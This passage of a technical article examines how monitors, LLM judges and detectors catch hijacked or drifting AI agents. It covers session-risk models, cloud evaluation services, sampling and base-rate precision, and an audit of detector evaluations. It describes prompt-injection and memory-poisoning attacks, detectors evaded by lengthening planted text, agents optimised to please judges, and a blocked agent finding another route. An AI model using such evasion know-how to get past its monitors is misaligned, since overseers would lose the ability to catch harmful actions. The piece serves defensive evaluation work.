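| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging code | 67 | 2 |

They therefore fitted a separate chain for each type of task. In communication tasks, a session at the "mild" level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance stayed below 5% at every level. They fitted the chains on 285 traces and tested the monitor on the other 72, of which 38 contained a violation.

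| Monitor | Violations detected | Safe traces flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| LLM judge, one step at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| LLM judge, with the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

SafetyDrift's warnings came 3.7 steps before the violation on average, but most of this result could come from knowing the type of task rather than from watching the agent. Across all 357 traces, a monitor that flagged every communication and data-handling task, regardless of what the agent did, would catch 180 of 186 violations (97%) and flag 20 of 171 safe traces (12%). Those rates are almost the same as SafetyDrift's. In the chain for data handling, the chance of a violation within five steps was at least 56% from every level, so a threshold of 0.4 to 0.5, the range that Dhodapkar and Pishori favor, flags those tasks whatever the agent does.

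The definition of a violation is also crude. The software records a violation when the agent sends an email after reading sensitive data, but doesn't check whether the email contains any, so some of the 100 violations in communication tasks may have been harmless summaries. The comparison with the keyword monitor may also be unfair. Dhodapkar and Pishori fault the monitor for reacting only when the agent calls a dangerous tool, but that is early enough if the system can block the call.

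They also report that every agent will eventually commit a violation if it runs unsupervised. This follows from their model's assumptions that risk never falls and sessions never end. They acknowledge that real agents finish their tasks and stop.

If the shop used these chains unchanged, its refund agent would set off alarms every day. An ordinary session with a lookup, a refund and an email reaches "mild", which is enough for an alarm in a communication task. The $40 and $900 refunds would also get the same tag, because the tag doesn't depend on the amount. A running session tag is a sound idea, but the shop would have to define violations by recipient, content and amount, then fit the chain to its own traces.

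### Acting in time without asking too often

How useful a tag is depends on when it arrives. As of May 2026, all of Entra's agent detections ran offline, after the sign-in. Microsoft says offline detections in ID Protection generally take up to 48 hours to appear in reports. The refund agent issues 2,000 refunds a week, averaging $62.50 each, so it pays out about $36,000 in 48 hours. A tag that late can help staff find the damage and stop more of it, but it can't prevent the first losses.

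Checks on single actions and sessions can run before each call. Dhodapkar and Pishori stress that their monitor takes less than a microsecond, compared with about 0.6 seconds for an LLM judge. That speed does not apply to the 15% of steps for which their system needed a language model to classify the action. The difference hardly matters to the shop, since a customer can wait another half-second for a refund, but it matters more for agents that make thousands of calls a minute.

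Asking a person is the safest response to a doubtful call, but only if the person reads the request. About 20% of refunds exceed $100, so a rule that sends them all to staff would create 400 requests a week, or about 13 hours of work at two minutes each. If one request in 400 is wrong, a reviewer will approve hundreds of good requests before seeing a bad one, and may by then be approving them out of habit.

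According to a Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog post, people who build autonomous agents often see confirmations as friction and prefer to run the agent in a restricted environment. The post also says that no MCP software shows the annotations in its approval requests, so people decide without information that the software may already have. A useful approval request for a refund would show the price paid, the proposed amount, the customer's earlier refunds and the rule that triggered the request.

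The shop can send staff fewer requests by asking for approval only when an action is both harmful and hard to undo. It can block actions the agent should never take, such as refunding more than the price paid, because there is nothing for a person to decide. It can allow actions where a mistake would do little harm and inspect a random sample of them later. If staff approve 399 requests out of 400, the limit for requiring approval is probably too low, but staff may also have stopped paying attention. The shop can check this by including a few deliberately wrong test requests.

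Large companies face the same problem with alerts. *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that security staff can't check every warning once thousands of agents are running. Microsoft's answer is to let other AI agents, which it calls Guardian Agents, investigate warnings and apply some restrictions, while people set the policies and make the important decisions. This saves time, but a guardian that reads the same malicious email as the first agent might be misled by it too. The shop should give the guardian the email's text as evidence, and let it tighten an agent's permissions but never loosen them.

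### Recovering after an agent has left its task

An agent will sometimes get past these checks, and somebody then has to find out where it went wrong and what needs repair. In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (August 2026), El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues trained a small language model to do this. By "drift" they mean that an agent departs from its task within a session.

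1. A separate detector names the step where it suspects the trouble began. The small model checks whether that step fits the task.

2. If the step doesn't fit, the model lists any changes the agent made to outside systems. It then reads the documentation of the apps involved and judges whether each change is reversible.

3. The model moves back one step and repeats the check until several steps in a row fit the task.

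4. If the agent only read things, software rolls back its message history to before the trouble and lets it try again. If it changed anything, the software sends a report to a person.

If the cause is still there, such as a malicious email in the inbox, the agent also gets a warning so that the same email doesn't mislead it again.

El Hamraoui and colleagues tested this on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for uses such as email, payments and music. They diverted agents by inserting a malicious instruction into the message history. The table shows the percentage of task goals completed.

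| Agent, and whether the cause persists | Not diverted | Diverted, no recovery | Recovery by the small model | Recovery by the agent's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, cause gone | 35.3 | 0 | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| GPT-4o, cause persists | 42.5 | 0 | 35.0 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, cause persists | 20.0 | 0 | 7.5 | 12.5 |

Recovery restored most of GPT-4o's performance, while the weaker GPT-4o-mini often failed to use the warning. The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-4o scored 35.3% in one undisturbed test and 42.5% in the other, so a gap of a few points means little. The small model also had help from the separate detector, which indicated where to start looking.

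More importantly, all these tests involved agents that had only read things. The system doesn't yet undo any changes itself, and sends a session to a person even if every change is reversible. Training also helped the better of the two small models least with judging reversibility. A second language model graded its answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and the grade rose from 0.72 to 0.78 for judging reversibility, compared with 0.66 to 0.95 for deciding whether a step fits the task.

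Simply rolling back the refund agent could make matters worse. If software erased the $80 payment for the lamp from the agent's history, the agent would have no record of it and might send another $40. Before the agent restarts, the shop has to check the payment provider's records and add the true state of the order to the new history.

The shop can also make some irreversible actions reversible by delaying them. It could hold each outside email for ten minutes and each refund above $100 for a day, and cancel them if an alarm goes off. The hold has to last longer than detection takes, so a one-day hold would not be enough if detection took two days.

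## What managed services now offer for agents

A one-day hold on refunds helps only if something examines the agent's session within that day. Amazon, Google and Microsoft now offer services that examine agents' sessions, and all three built them as new products alongside their drift monitors. Amazon has closed SageMaker Model Monitor to new customers and directs them to open-source drift tools rather than to its agent service. Google and Microsoft still offer drift monitoring for models that use tabular data.

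Like older drift monitors, the agent services capture data, take a sample, compare a score with a threshold and plot the results on a dashboard. A drift monitor's score is the distance between two distributions, while the agent services mostly get their scores from an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output or trace against written criteria.

### Amazon's scores for sampled sessions

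Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's platform for building and running agents. Its evaluation service left preview on March 31, 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026).

1. The agent's software writes OpenTelemetry traces to CloudWatch, which also receives Model Monitor's results. The agent can run outside AgentCore.

2. The service selects a share of the sessions. AWS's *Create online evaluation* gives a default of 10% and a range from 0.01% to 100%. The team can also add up to five filters.

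3. When a session has been idle for a set time, 15 minutes by default, up to ten evaluators score it.

4. The service writes the scores and the judge's explanations back to the logs, where the team can set alarms on them.

A score that arrives after 15 minutes is too late to block a payment, but it could be used to cancel one on a one-day hold if the service sampled that session. In AWS's sample code, a sampling rate of 1.0 means 1%, so an engineer who reads it as 100% will evaluate only one session in a hundred.

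The 13 built-in evaluators score whole sessions, single responses or single tool calls. (AWS calls the response level a "trace", meaning one exchange with the user.) One tool-call evaluator scores whether the agent selected the right tool, and another scores whether it took the right parameters from the user's request. If a customer demands a $400 refund for a $40 lamp and the agent pays it, the second score could be high because the amount matches the request.

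A custom evaluator can close that gap. It can be another LLM judge that applies the shop's own criteria, or ordinary code that compares each refund with the price paid. Code is better for any rule the shop can state exactly, because it gives the same answer every time.

AWS's *Evaluation types* describes two further modes. In on-demand evaluation, a team submits chosen traces, such as those from a session that led to a complaint. Batch evaluation scores many sessions at once and can check them against an expected sequence of tool calls, which is useful for comparing an agent's behavior before and after a new prompt.

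None of these modes stops an action. AWS has a separate service for that, Policy, which intercepts every tool call passing through AgentCore's gateway and applies written rules. AWS announced it in preview in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025). In December 2026 AWS added IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026).

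### Amazon's travel demonstration

AWS staff demonstrated the evaluation service at a conference in December 2025, and Kazuya published an automatic transcript in *Improve agent quality in production with Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations*. Their example was a travel company whose agent had begun to answer budget questions with a general web search instead of its budget calculator. Response times and error rates looked normal. In a 2% sample of sessions, the tool-selection score had fallen from 0.91 to 0.3 and helpfulness was down by about 15%, while the parameter score was stable. The judge's explanations indicated that the agent should have used the calculator, and the staff traced the fault to a prompt edit that had removed the instructions on when to use each tool.

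This is a vendor's demonstration, so it shows what the service is for but not how often it works. The fault was also easy to detect. An agent that swaps a calculator for a search engine changes its mix of tools, so PSI on the tool shares would probably have raised an alarm without a judge. The judge also named the tool the agent should have used, which a drift metric can't do.

### Google's two detectors

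Google introduced Agent Anomaly Detection in April 2026. It looks for threats, where Amazon's evaluators mostly score quality, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* (2026) describes it as a combination of statistical models and an LLM judge. It reviews traces after the fact, so it doesn't slow the agent down. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* divides the work into three layers:

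- Fast statistical and machine-learning models pick out unusual sessions.
- A second analysis examines those sessions, decides whether each is a threat and explains why.
- A third goes through the individual tool calls and their parameters.

The first layer looks for outliers, which makes it the closest thing to drift monitoring in any of these agent services. But Google's overview doesn't specify what each session is compared with, so an agent that has opened strangers' records since its first day might look normal.

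Filtering first saves money, but harmful sessions that the first layer misses never reach the later analysis. If the first layer picked out 60% of harmful sessions and the later analysis recognized 80% of those, the service would catch 48% of all harmful sessions.

The threats that Google's detector covers include tool misuse, privilege abuse, agents abandoning their assigned role, and runaway use of computing power. Customers have to request access through a form and then turn the service on for each agent. The agent must use Google's development kit and runtime, keep its logs in the United States, and record the full text of prompts and responses. Customers therefore have to weigh the detector's benefits against the privacy risk of storing that text.

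Agent Platform Threat Detection is a separate product that monitors the computing environment around the agent. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists detectors for malicious programs, cryptocurrency mining, reverse shells (connections that let an attacker control a machine) and suspicious audit log entries. Most of these detectors are still in preview.

Some of its findings carry a severity, a risk level that Google largely sets in advance for each type of event. Port scanning by an agent is rated low by default, and copying a database to storage outside the company is rated high. When an agent's account looks up its own permissions, the severity is low if the lookup was allowed and high if it wasn't. These detectors would probably miss an excessive refund made through the approved payment tool, because it involves no strange program or forbidden access.

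### Microsoft's evaluations in Foundry

Microsoft made evaluation and monitoring in Foundry, its platform for AI applications and agents, generally available in March 2026. The service scores a sample of live traffic, much as Amazon's does, and links each score to the trace it was based on. Teams can set an alert on any score through Azure Monitor, the system that already monitors their servers.

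Microsoft's *Agent evaluators* lists separate scores for tool selection and tool inputs, plus an overall score for tool calls that also covers redundancy. The redundancy criterion may or may not lower the score for the lamp session with the double refund, because the agent tried again only after an error.

Microsoft also offers scheduled evaluation on test datasets "to detect system drift". Drift has a different meaning here. It is a change in the agent's scores when the service reruns it on the same test cases. This is close to the weekly replay of fixed complaints described earlier. With live traffic, by contrast, scores can fall simply because customers have started to ask harder questions.

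The service also limits evaluations to 100 an hour by default and skips the rest, according to Microsoft's *Monitor agents with the Agent Monitoring Dashboard*. If an agent gives 1,000 responses in a busy hour, the service would skip at least 900 of them, and that may be when monitoring matters most. The team can raise the limit.

### What an alarm means now

| | Drift monitor | Amazon's and Microsoft's evaluations | Google's Agent Anomaly Detection |
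|---|---|---|---|
| Captured data | Inputs and outputs of each prediction | Messages, tool calls and results | Messages, tool calls and logs |
| Baseline | Training data or earlier traffic | None for a single score, earlier scores for a trend | Not specified for the first layer |
| Score | Distance between distributions | Judge's score for a session, response or tool call | Verdict on a session, with an explanation |
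| Timing | Usually hourly to monthly | After the response or session, on a sample | Soon after the activity, on sessions the first layer picks out |
| Meaning of an alarm | The data have changed | The judge gave low scores | A session looks like a known type of threat |

A judge can score a single session, which barely moves a drift metric, and penalize a fault that an agent has had since its first day. It can also estimate quality when there will never be a correct answer to compare against.

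A judge model's score depends on which model is used, whereas anyone who calculates a drift metric on the same data gets the same number. The judge is also limited by its written criteria. If an agent starts adding $5 to every refund as an apology and no criterion covers this, the judge may rate the extra payment as helpful, while a drift metric on the refund as a share of the price would jump.

### What NIST found missing

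Older monitoring tools cover only a small part of what advanced systems need, according to NIST report AI 800-4 by Rao and colleagues (March 2026). The report's six categories of monitoring show how much those tools leave out. Drift belongs to the first category, which is whether the system still works as intended. The other five cover infrastructure, people's interaction with the system, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on society.

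The report is a survey of expert opinion and literature. NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal agencies, one for outside experts and a larger one for members of its AI consortium. Two reviewers sorted remarks from participants and excerpts from 87 papers by theme. The report counts more than 250 participants, though its figures for the three workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. This method is good for finding out what practitioners struggle with, but it can't establish how well any tool performs. The workshops also took place before Amazon's and Google's agent services existed.

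Three of the gaps bear directly on those services.

**Drift.** Participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and how to watch for drift when the team keeps intervening in response to its monitoring. An agent whose prompt changes every week has no stable period to use as a baseline. The new services can plot scores across these changes, but the team still has to record each change to explain why scores rise or fall. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP02 Evaluate and track ongoing agent performance* recommends keeping such a record.

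The new services only partly meet the participants' wish for better baselines and thresholds. AWS advises setting alerts on thresholds and on lasting declines rather than single dips, but it doesn't suggest numbers. Microsoft suggests investigating when fewer than 95% of an agent's runs finish successfully, but for judges' scores it refers users to each evaluator's documentation. A team can set these thresholds from its own history, as it would for a drift metric.

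**Logging.** Participants had trouble collecting logs from systems spread over many machines, and according to one paper in the review, delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant. The cloud services collect traces in one place if every part of the system sends them there. One AWS evaluation can read up to five groups of logs. If the shop's payment provider keeps its own records, no judge will receive them unless the shop adds them to the trace.

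### What a sample leaves out

With a sampling rate of s, the chance that at least one of k harmful sessions is in the sample is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

| Sampling rate | One harmful session | At least one of five | Harmful sessions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 299 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 149 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.41 | 29 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.97 | 5 |

At Amazon's default sampling rate of 10%, an average of nine harmful sessions would be missed before one was sampled for the judge. If each sent $5,000 to a stranger, the shop would have lost an average of $50,000 by then, including the sampled session. The presenters at Amazon's conference recommended a rate of 1% to 2% for routine monitoring.

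Such sampling rates make sense for estimating averages. The refund agent handles 2,000 sessions a week, so a 2% sample contains 40. If the agent selects the right tool in 91% of sessions, the standard error of the weekly figure is about 4.5 percentage points. A fall to 30% would be obvious, but a fall to 88% would not stand out, even in a 10% sample of 200 sessions, where the standard error is still 2 points.

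The shop can do much better by evaluating every session with a refund above $100 (about 400 a week) and a random 10% of the others, for a total of 560 a week. Code that checks exact rules is cheap enough to run on all 2,000 sessions.

Microsoft is automating this kind of selection. *Build 2026* (Kohlmeier, 2026) announced a preview of "intelligent trace sampling", which filters live traces for the most informative ones. This should find more problems for the same money, but the sample's average score is a poor estimate of the average for ordinary traffic. Suppose 40 of the shop's 2,000 sessions are bad, and the filter picks 200 sessions that include 30 of them. The sample is 15% bad, although the true share is 2%. If a better filter later finds 38 of the 40, the figure rises to 19% even though the agent hasn't changed. The team needs a separate random sample to track trends.

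### How far to trust the judge

Selecting a harmful session doesn't help if the judge then approves it. In the SafetyDrift experiment, the two LLM judges caught only 53% and 58% of the sessions with a violation. The judge with more context had the higher rate but also flagged more safe sessions. The extra context seems to have made it more likely to flag any session without making it much better at distinguishing violations from safe sessions, though the differences are only two or three sessions and could be due to chance.

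If the shop's judge caught the same 53% of harmful sessions, checking a 10% sample would detect a single harmful session with probability 0.05. It would detect at least one of five with probability 0.24, compared with 0.41 if the judge caught every harmful session in the sample.

Those figures may be too pessimistic for the commercial services. The experiment defined a violation crudely, so some of the judge's verdicts that were counted as misses may have been correct. Amazon's presenters also said that their judge receives the full conversation, the list of available tools and detailed criteria, and must write its reasoning before giving a score. These precautions are sensible, but this is a vendor's description of its own design and includes no error rates. AWS's *Third-party evaluators* says that AWS has tested and benchmarked its own evaluators, also without giving figures, and makes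 no claim about the quality of the open-source evaluators that AWS hosts.

A written explanation helps staff catch the judge's mistakes, because they can compare the stated reasons with the trace. The explanation is weaker evidence that the score is right, since the same model wrote both. AWS recommends regular human review to validate the scores and find blind spots.

Scores become less trustworthy once a team starts working to raise them. In another part of Amazon's demonstration, a presenter had a language model summarize the problems the judge had flagged, rewrote the agent's prompt to address them, and showed that the scores had gone up. Microsoft's agent optimizer, in private preview in June 2026, automates a similar loop. In either case, higher scores may mean that the agent has improved, or only that it now writes in a way the judge rates highly. Participants in the NIST workshops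 raised this concern as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable when people use it as a target. Human review, or a count of the refunds the shop later had to correct, would help to tell the two apart.

### When the judge changes

A trend in judges' scores can move because the agent changed or because the judge did. Suppose the agent selects the wrong tool in a share p of its calls. If the judge catches a share s of the wrong calls and wrongly flags a share f of the right ones, the reported error rate is

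s × p + f × (1 − p)

| | True error rate (p) | Wrong calls caught (s) | Right calls flagged (f) | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 5% | 60% | 4% | 6.8% |
| Stricter judge, same agent | 5% | 90% | 10% | 14.0% |
| More lenient judge, worse agent | 10% | 60% | 1% | 6.9% |

In the second row, the reported error rate doubles although the agent performs as well as before. The agent's actual error rate doubles in the third row, but the rate on the dashboard doesn't change.

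Customers have limited control over such changes. They can't modify AWS's built-in evaluators, and AWS's *Evaluators* says the company will continue to improve them. An improvement can abruptly shift an existing customer's scores. AWS also chooses the judge model for the open-source evaluators it manages and decides when to upgrade the library.

A team can instead derive its own evaluator from a built-in one and specify the judge model, preferably a dated version, but the prompt and scoring scale still come from AWS. With a fully custom judge, the team also sets the prompt and scale, and AWS locks the judge against edits while an evaluation is running. The team is then responsible for the judge's quality and will have to replace the model when the provider retires it.

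The shop can detect changes in whichever judge it uses by rescoring a fixed set of old traces every week through on-demand evaluation. Because the traces stay the same, any change in their scores comes from the judge. Scoring the set twice on the same day shows how much the scores vary by chance.

Suppose the set contains 200 sessions, and the judge passes or fails each one. After an update, 11 sessions go from pass to fail and 3 from fail to pass, so the pass rate drops by 4 percentage points. A similar drop in live traffic that week would be no reason to suspect the agent. To see whether the new judge is better or merely stricter, staff should read the 14 sessions on which the two versions disagree. If the shop is replacing the judge, it should run the old and new judges on the same live sessions for a few weeks, then start a new trend line with a new threshold when it switches.

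## Testing a detector of harmful agent behavior before relying on it

Before the shop relies on an LLM judge or any other detector, it needs to know what fraction of the detector's alarms will be correct. Vendors and researchers usually publish how often a detector catches harmful sessions and how often it flags harmless ones. The fraction of correct alarms also depends on the base rate, the share of sessions that are harmful, which differs between companies.

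### From error rates to precision

Let π be the base rate, d the share of harmful sessions that the detector flags, and f the share of harmless sessions that it flags (the false-positive rate). Out of N sessions, πN are harmful, and the detector flags dπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are harmless, and it flags f(1 − π)N of those. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

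Suppose 20 of 1,000 sessions are harmful, and a detector catches 80% of harmful sessions with a 5% false-positive rate. It raises 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones (5% of 980), so its precision is 16/65, or about 0.25. The table shows the same detector at other base rates and the false-positive rate it would need for half of its alarms to be correct.

| Base rate | Precision | False-positive rate needed for a precision of 0.5 |
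|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 80% |
| 10% | 0.64 | 8.9% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.016 | 0.08% |

Catching more of the harmful sessions barely improves precision. At a 2% base rate, a detector that caught all of them would have a precision of only 0.29. Halving the false-positive rate to 2.5% instead would raise precision to 0.40.

Axelsson brought this argument into computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. Even if a detector caught all of them, a third of its alarms would be false at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 98% would be false at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Several of the detectors whose published results Axelsson reviewed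 had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high.

Axelsson expected staff to ignore a system if half its alarms were false. This was a guess based on studies of power stations and other industrial plants, because nobody had tested it in computer security. A detector with a precision of 0.25, where only one in four alarms is real, can still be worth using if the benefit of catching one harmful session outweighs the work of reading four alarms, but staff have to read all four with the same care.

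A detector's false-positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per call or per session. The refund agent makes about five calls per session, so a detector that wrongly flags 5% of harmless calls will flag about 23% of harmless sessions if its errors are independent. The shop should ask vendors which rate they are quoting.

Few companies have published anything like a base rate. SecurityBrief, a security news site, reports that OpenAI ran a monitor on tens of millions of its own coding agents' sessions over five months, and about 1,000 set off a moderate-severity alert. That is at most about 1 in 10,000, and many of those cases were OpenAI's deliberate tests. The count also leaves out anything the monitor missed, so it is only a rough guide to the base rate. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the detector in the table would raise more than 600 false alarms for every correct one.

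### What eleven evaluations left out

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (October 2026) audited eleven evaluations of such detectors. A hijacked agent is one that follows instructions an attacker has planted in something it reads, such as an email. In the test sets that mixed attacks or other anomalies with normal samples, the attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. The detector from the table would have a precision of 0.75 with 16% attacks and 0.99 with 86%.

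None of the eleven audited studies varied the share of attacks. Six reported no test on data from a second source, and only one tested its detector against attackers who adapt to it. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed better studies.

Abbasi and colleagues then ran the missing tests on two public benchmarks, AgentDrift and AgentDojo. AgentDrift contains 12,536 synthetic sessions generated by a Llama model, covering 103 tools for email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. Some of its harmless sessions are "hard negatives", which are difficult to tell from attacks. AgentDojo contains recorded runs of real models in simulated workplaces. The researchers used 2,294 of its sessions in which an attack had succeeded and 392 without any attack.

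They tested several kinds of detector:

- Two logistic regressions, one using ten facts about behavior (such as the number of calls and the length of tools' outputs) and the other also counting how often the agent calls each tool.
- A small neural network that reads the sequence of tool names as well as the ten facts.
- Two detectors that read the full text of each session. One uses word frequencies, and the other converts each step into an embedding.
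- AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and asks whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. It needs no training on either benchmark.

For the trained detectors, the researchers set the threshold so that 80% of the attacks in the training data scored above it, and didn't adjust it afterwards. For AlignmentCheck, they mainly used its own rule, which flags a session if AlignmentCheck flags any step in it.

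### A high AUROC with mostly false alarms

Researchers often summarize a detector by its AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used earlier for classifiers. The AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half, so guessing scores 0.5. The base rate doesn't affect it, because the comparison always uses one session of each kind.

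The table shows results on AgentDrift. The last column assumes that 2% of sessions are attacked.

| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior and tool counts | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 0.076 |
| Sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 0.238 |
| Word frequencies | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | At least 0.77 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 0.073 |
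| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 0.054 |

The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would raise about 12 false alarms for every correct one. The near-perfect result for word frequencies is misleading because the detector had learned to recognize templates. AgentDrift's generator used a separate template for each type of session, so "2026" appeared in 74% of the benign training sessions and only 5% of the attacked ones.

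Precision also depended on which harmless sessions the test included. The detector that uses behavior and tool counts flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of hard negatives. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 0.117 if the harmless sessions were all ordinary and 0.039 if they were all hard negatives.

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes an extreme case, a detector meant to catch agents that send data out because an attacker has planted something in their memory. The study first measured false positives only on sessions with poisoned memories where the attack had failed. A follow-up tested the detector on 4,360 ordinary sessions in which agents recalled something from memory and emailed their team. It showed that the detector flags any session in which an agent recalls a memory before sending.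 The harmful and harmless sessions differed only in the recipient's address, which the detector was designed to ignore. The detector would be useless for the refund agent if that agent read its memory before each reply.

### Detectors that fail on new tools

Companies keep giving agents new tools, so Abbasi and colleagues tested three trained detectors while gradually hiding the tool names from them. The detector that did best when it could see the names did worst of the three once all of them were hidden.

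| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | Harmless sessions flagged, all known | Harmless sessions flagged, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Behavior and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |

The advantage from known tools was gone by the time about half of the calls went to unknown ones. The neural network has an input for unknown tools, but its training data contained none, so it never learned to use that input. Randomly replacing 20% of the tool names in training with "unknown" largely fixed this. The AUROC with no known tools rose to 0.794, and the false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% throughout.

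The rankings also reversed when the researchers trained on four of the five fields and tested on the fifth, whose tools did not appear in the training data. A similar test within AgentDojo did not consistently reproduce the reversal, so it may be less common with real agents than with AgentDrift's synthetic sessions.

Thresholds failed more widely. The embedding-based detector can handle an unfamiliar tool name and still ranked sessions well in new fields. But with its old threshold, it caught only 35% of attacks in banking, and in web browsing its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to about 11%.

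The behavioral detectors also relied heavily on the length of tools' outputs, which an attacker can change. After the researchers added 1,200 characters to the planted text, the detector with tool counts caught 3% of attacks, down from 77%, and the neural network caught none. The researchers did not check whether the longer attacks would still have fooled an agent.

### Detectors that fail on another benchmark

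None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift ranked AgentDojo's sessions better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The same types of detector scored between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the attacks in AgentDojo were not unusually hard to detect. The word-frequency detector scored 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo but 0.52 when trained on AgentDrift. Within AgentDojo, it could rely on five fixed attack phrases. Almost every compromised session contained at least one of them, and no harmless session contained any.

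Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson had warned about this kind of failure in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper on using machine learning to detect network intrusions. A classifier works well in a closed world, where its training data covers every kind of case it will meet. An anomaly detector can't rely on such coverage, because attackers invent new methods and harmless traffic also keeps changing. Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is much better at recognizing things similar to what it has seen than at finding things that don't belong. They also pointed out that an unusual event need not be an attack, and that mistakes are more serious in intrusion detection than in, say, product recommendations.

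The results for agents mostly support them, but AlignmentCheck is an important exception. It had not been trained on either benchmark, yet it had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo with the Llama model and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. It may do better on unfamiliar data because it judges whether an action serves the user's request, and that question stays the same when the tools change.

The detector ranked sessions well, but its alarms were still not usable. With the Llama model, it flagged 90% of compromised sessions and 17% of harmless ones, for a precision of 0.096 at a 2% attack rate. With Claude, it flagged only 3.8% of harmless sessions, for a precision of 0.32 on AgentDojo. The Claude version's precision on AgentDrift was 0.054, so a company that had seen only the AgentDojo result would have expected about six times that.

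These figures come from one pair of benchmarks and test transfer in only one direction, with few harmless sessions in AgentDojo. Meta had already evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, which may have inflated the monitor's results. On the other hand, the researchers ran it without the other filter in Meta's package and with models they chose themselves. They scored finished sessions, so the study doesn't measure how well a detector could stop an action in time.

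Abbasi and colleagues make seven recommendations for future evaluations:

1. Report precision at stated attack rates, such as 1% to 10%, alongside the AUROC.
2. Describe the harmless sessions, and give the false-positive rate for each type.
3. Report how many of the tool calls in the test use tools from the training data, and include a test with many new ones.
4. Set thresholds without using the test data. If new tools are likely, hide some tool names during training.
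5. Check how well a simple text classifier does, and change any cue that an attacker controls.
6. When a detector fails on a second benchmark, train one there too, to find out whether the task itself is possible.
7. Test ready-made monitors in the same way, using the decision rule they come with.

### How two detectors from 2026 do on these tests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks risky tool calls before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. A fast filter flags any doubtful call, and a slower stage reasons about the flagged calls. Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs, so those explanations, or instructions planted in the outputs, are less likely to lead to a wrong approval.

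The fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's staff. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous calls missed from 6.6% to 17%. At these rates, if 40 of the refund agent's 10,000 weekly calls were harmful, the fast filter alone would have a precision of 0.04 and the full system 0.45. With only 4 harmful calls a week, the full system's precision would fall to 0.08. Low precision matters less here than for alarms that people read, because a wrongly blocked agent usually finds another way to do the task.

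Anthropic measured false positives on ordinary traffic, which many studies don't do. The miss rate is less certain because it comes from only 52 real cases. It could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

The classifier did badly in an outside test on different work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 server-administration tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits of the agent's permission were not. More than a third of the agent's changes never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without a check. Of the 160 actions that did reach it, the classifier blocked 30% of the dangerous ones and 32% of the safe ones, so on these tasks a block was almost no evidence that an action was dangerous. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and Ji and colleagues don't regard their result as contradicting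 Anthropic's. But a company whose staff give vague instructions should expect results between the two.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked it, shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic and kept others secret for a second test. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the miss rate over both sets fell from 12% to 7%, with improvement on the secret attacks too. In a separate study, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while 1,053 paid testers who reviewed commands by hand stopped 14%, so a detector with many misses can still be better than the people it replaces.

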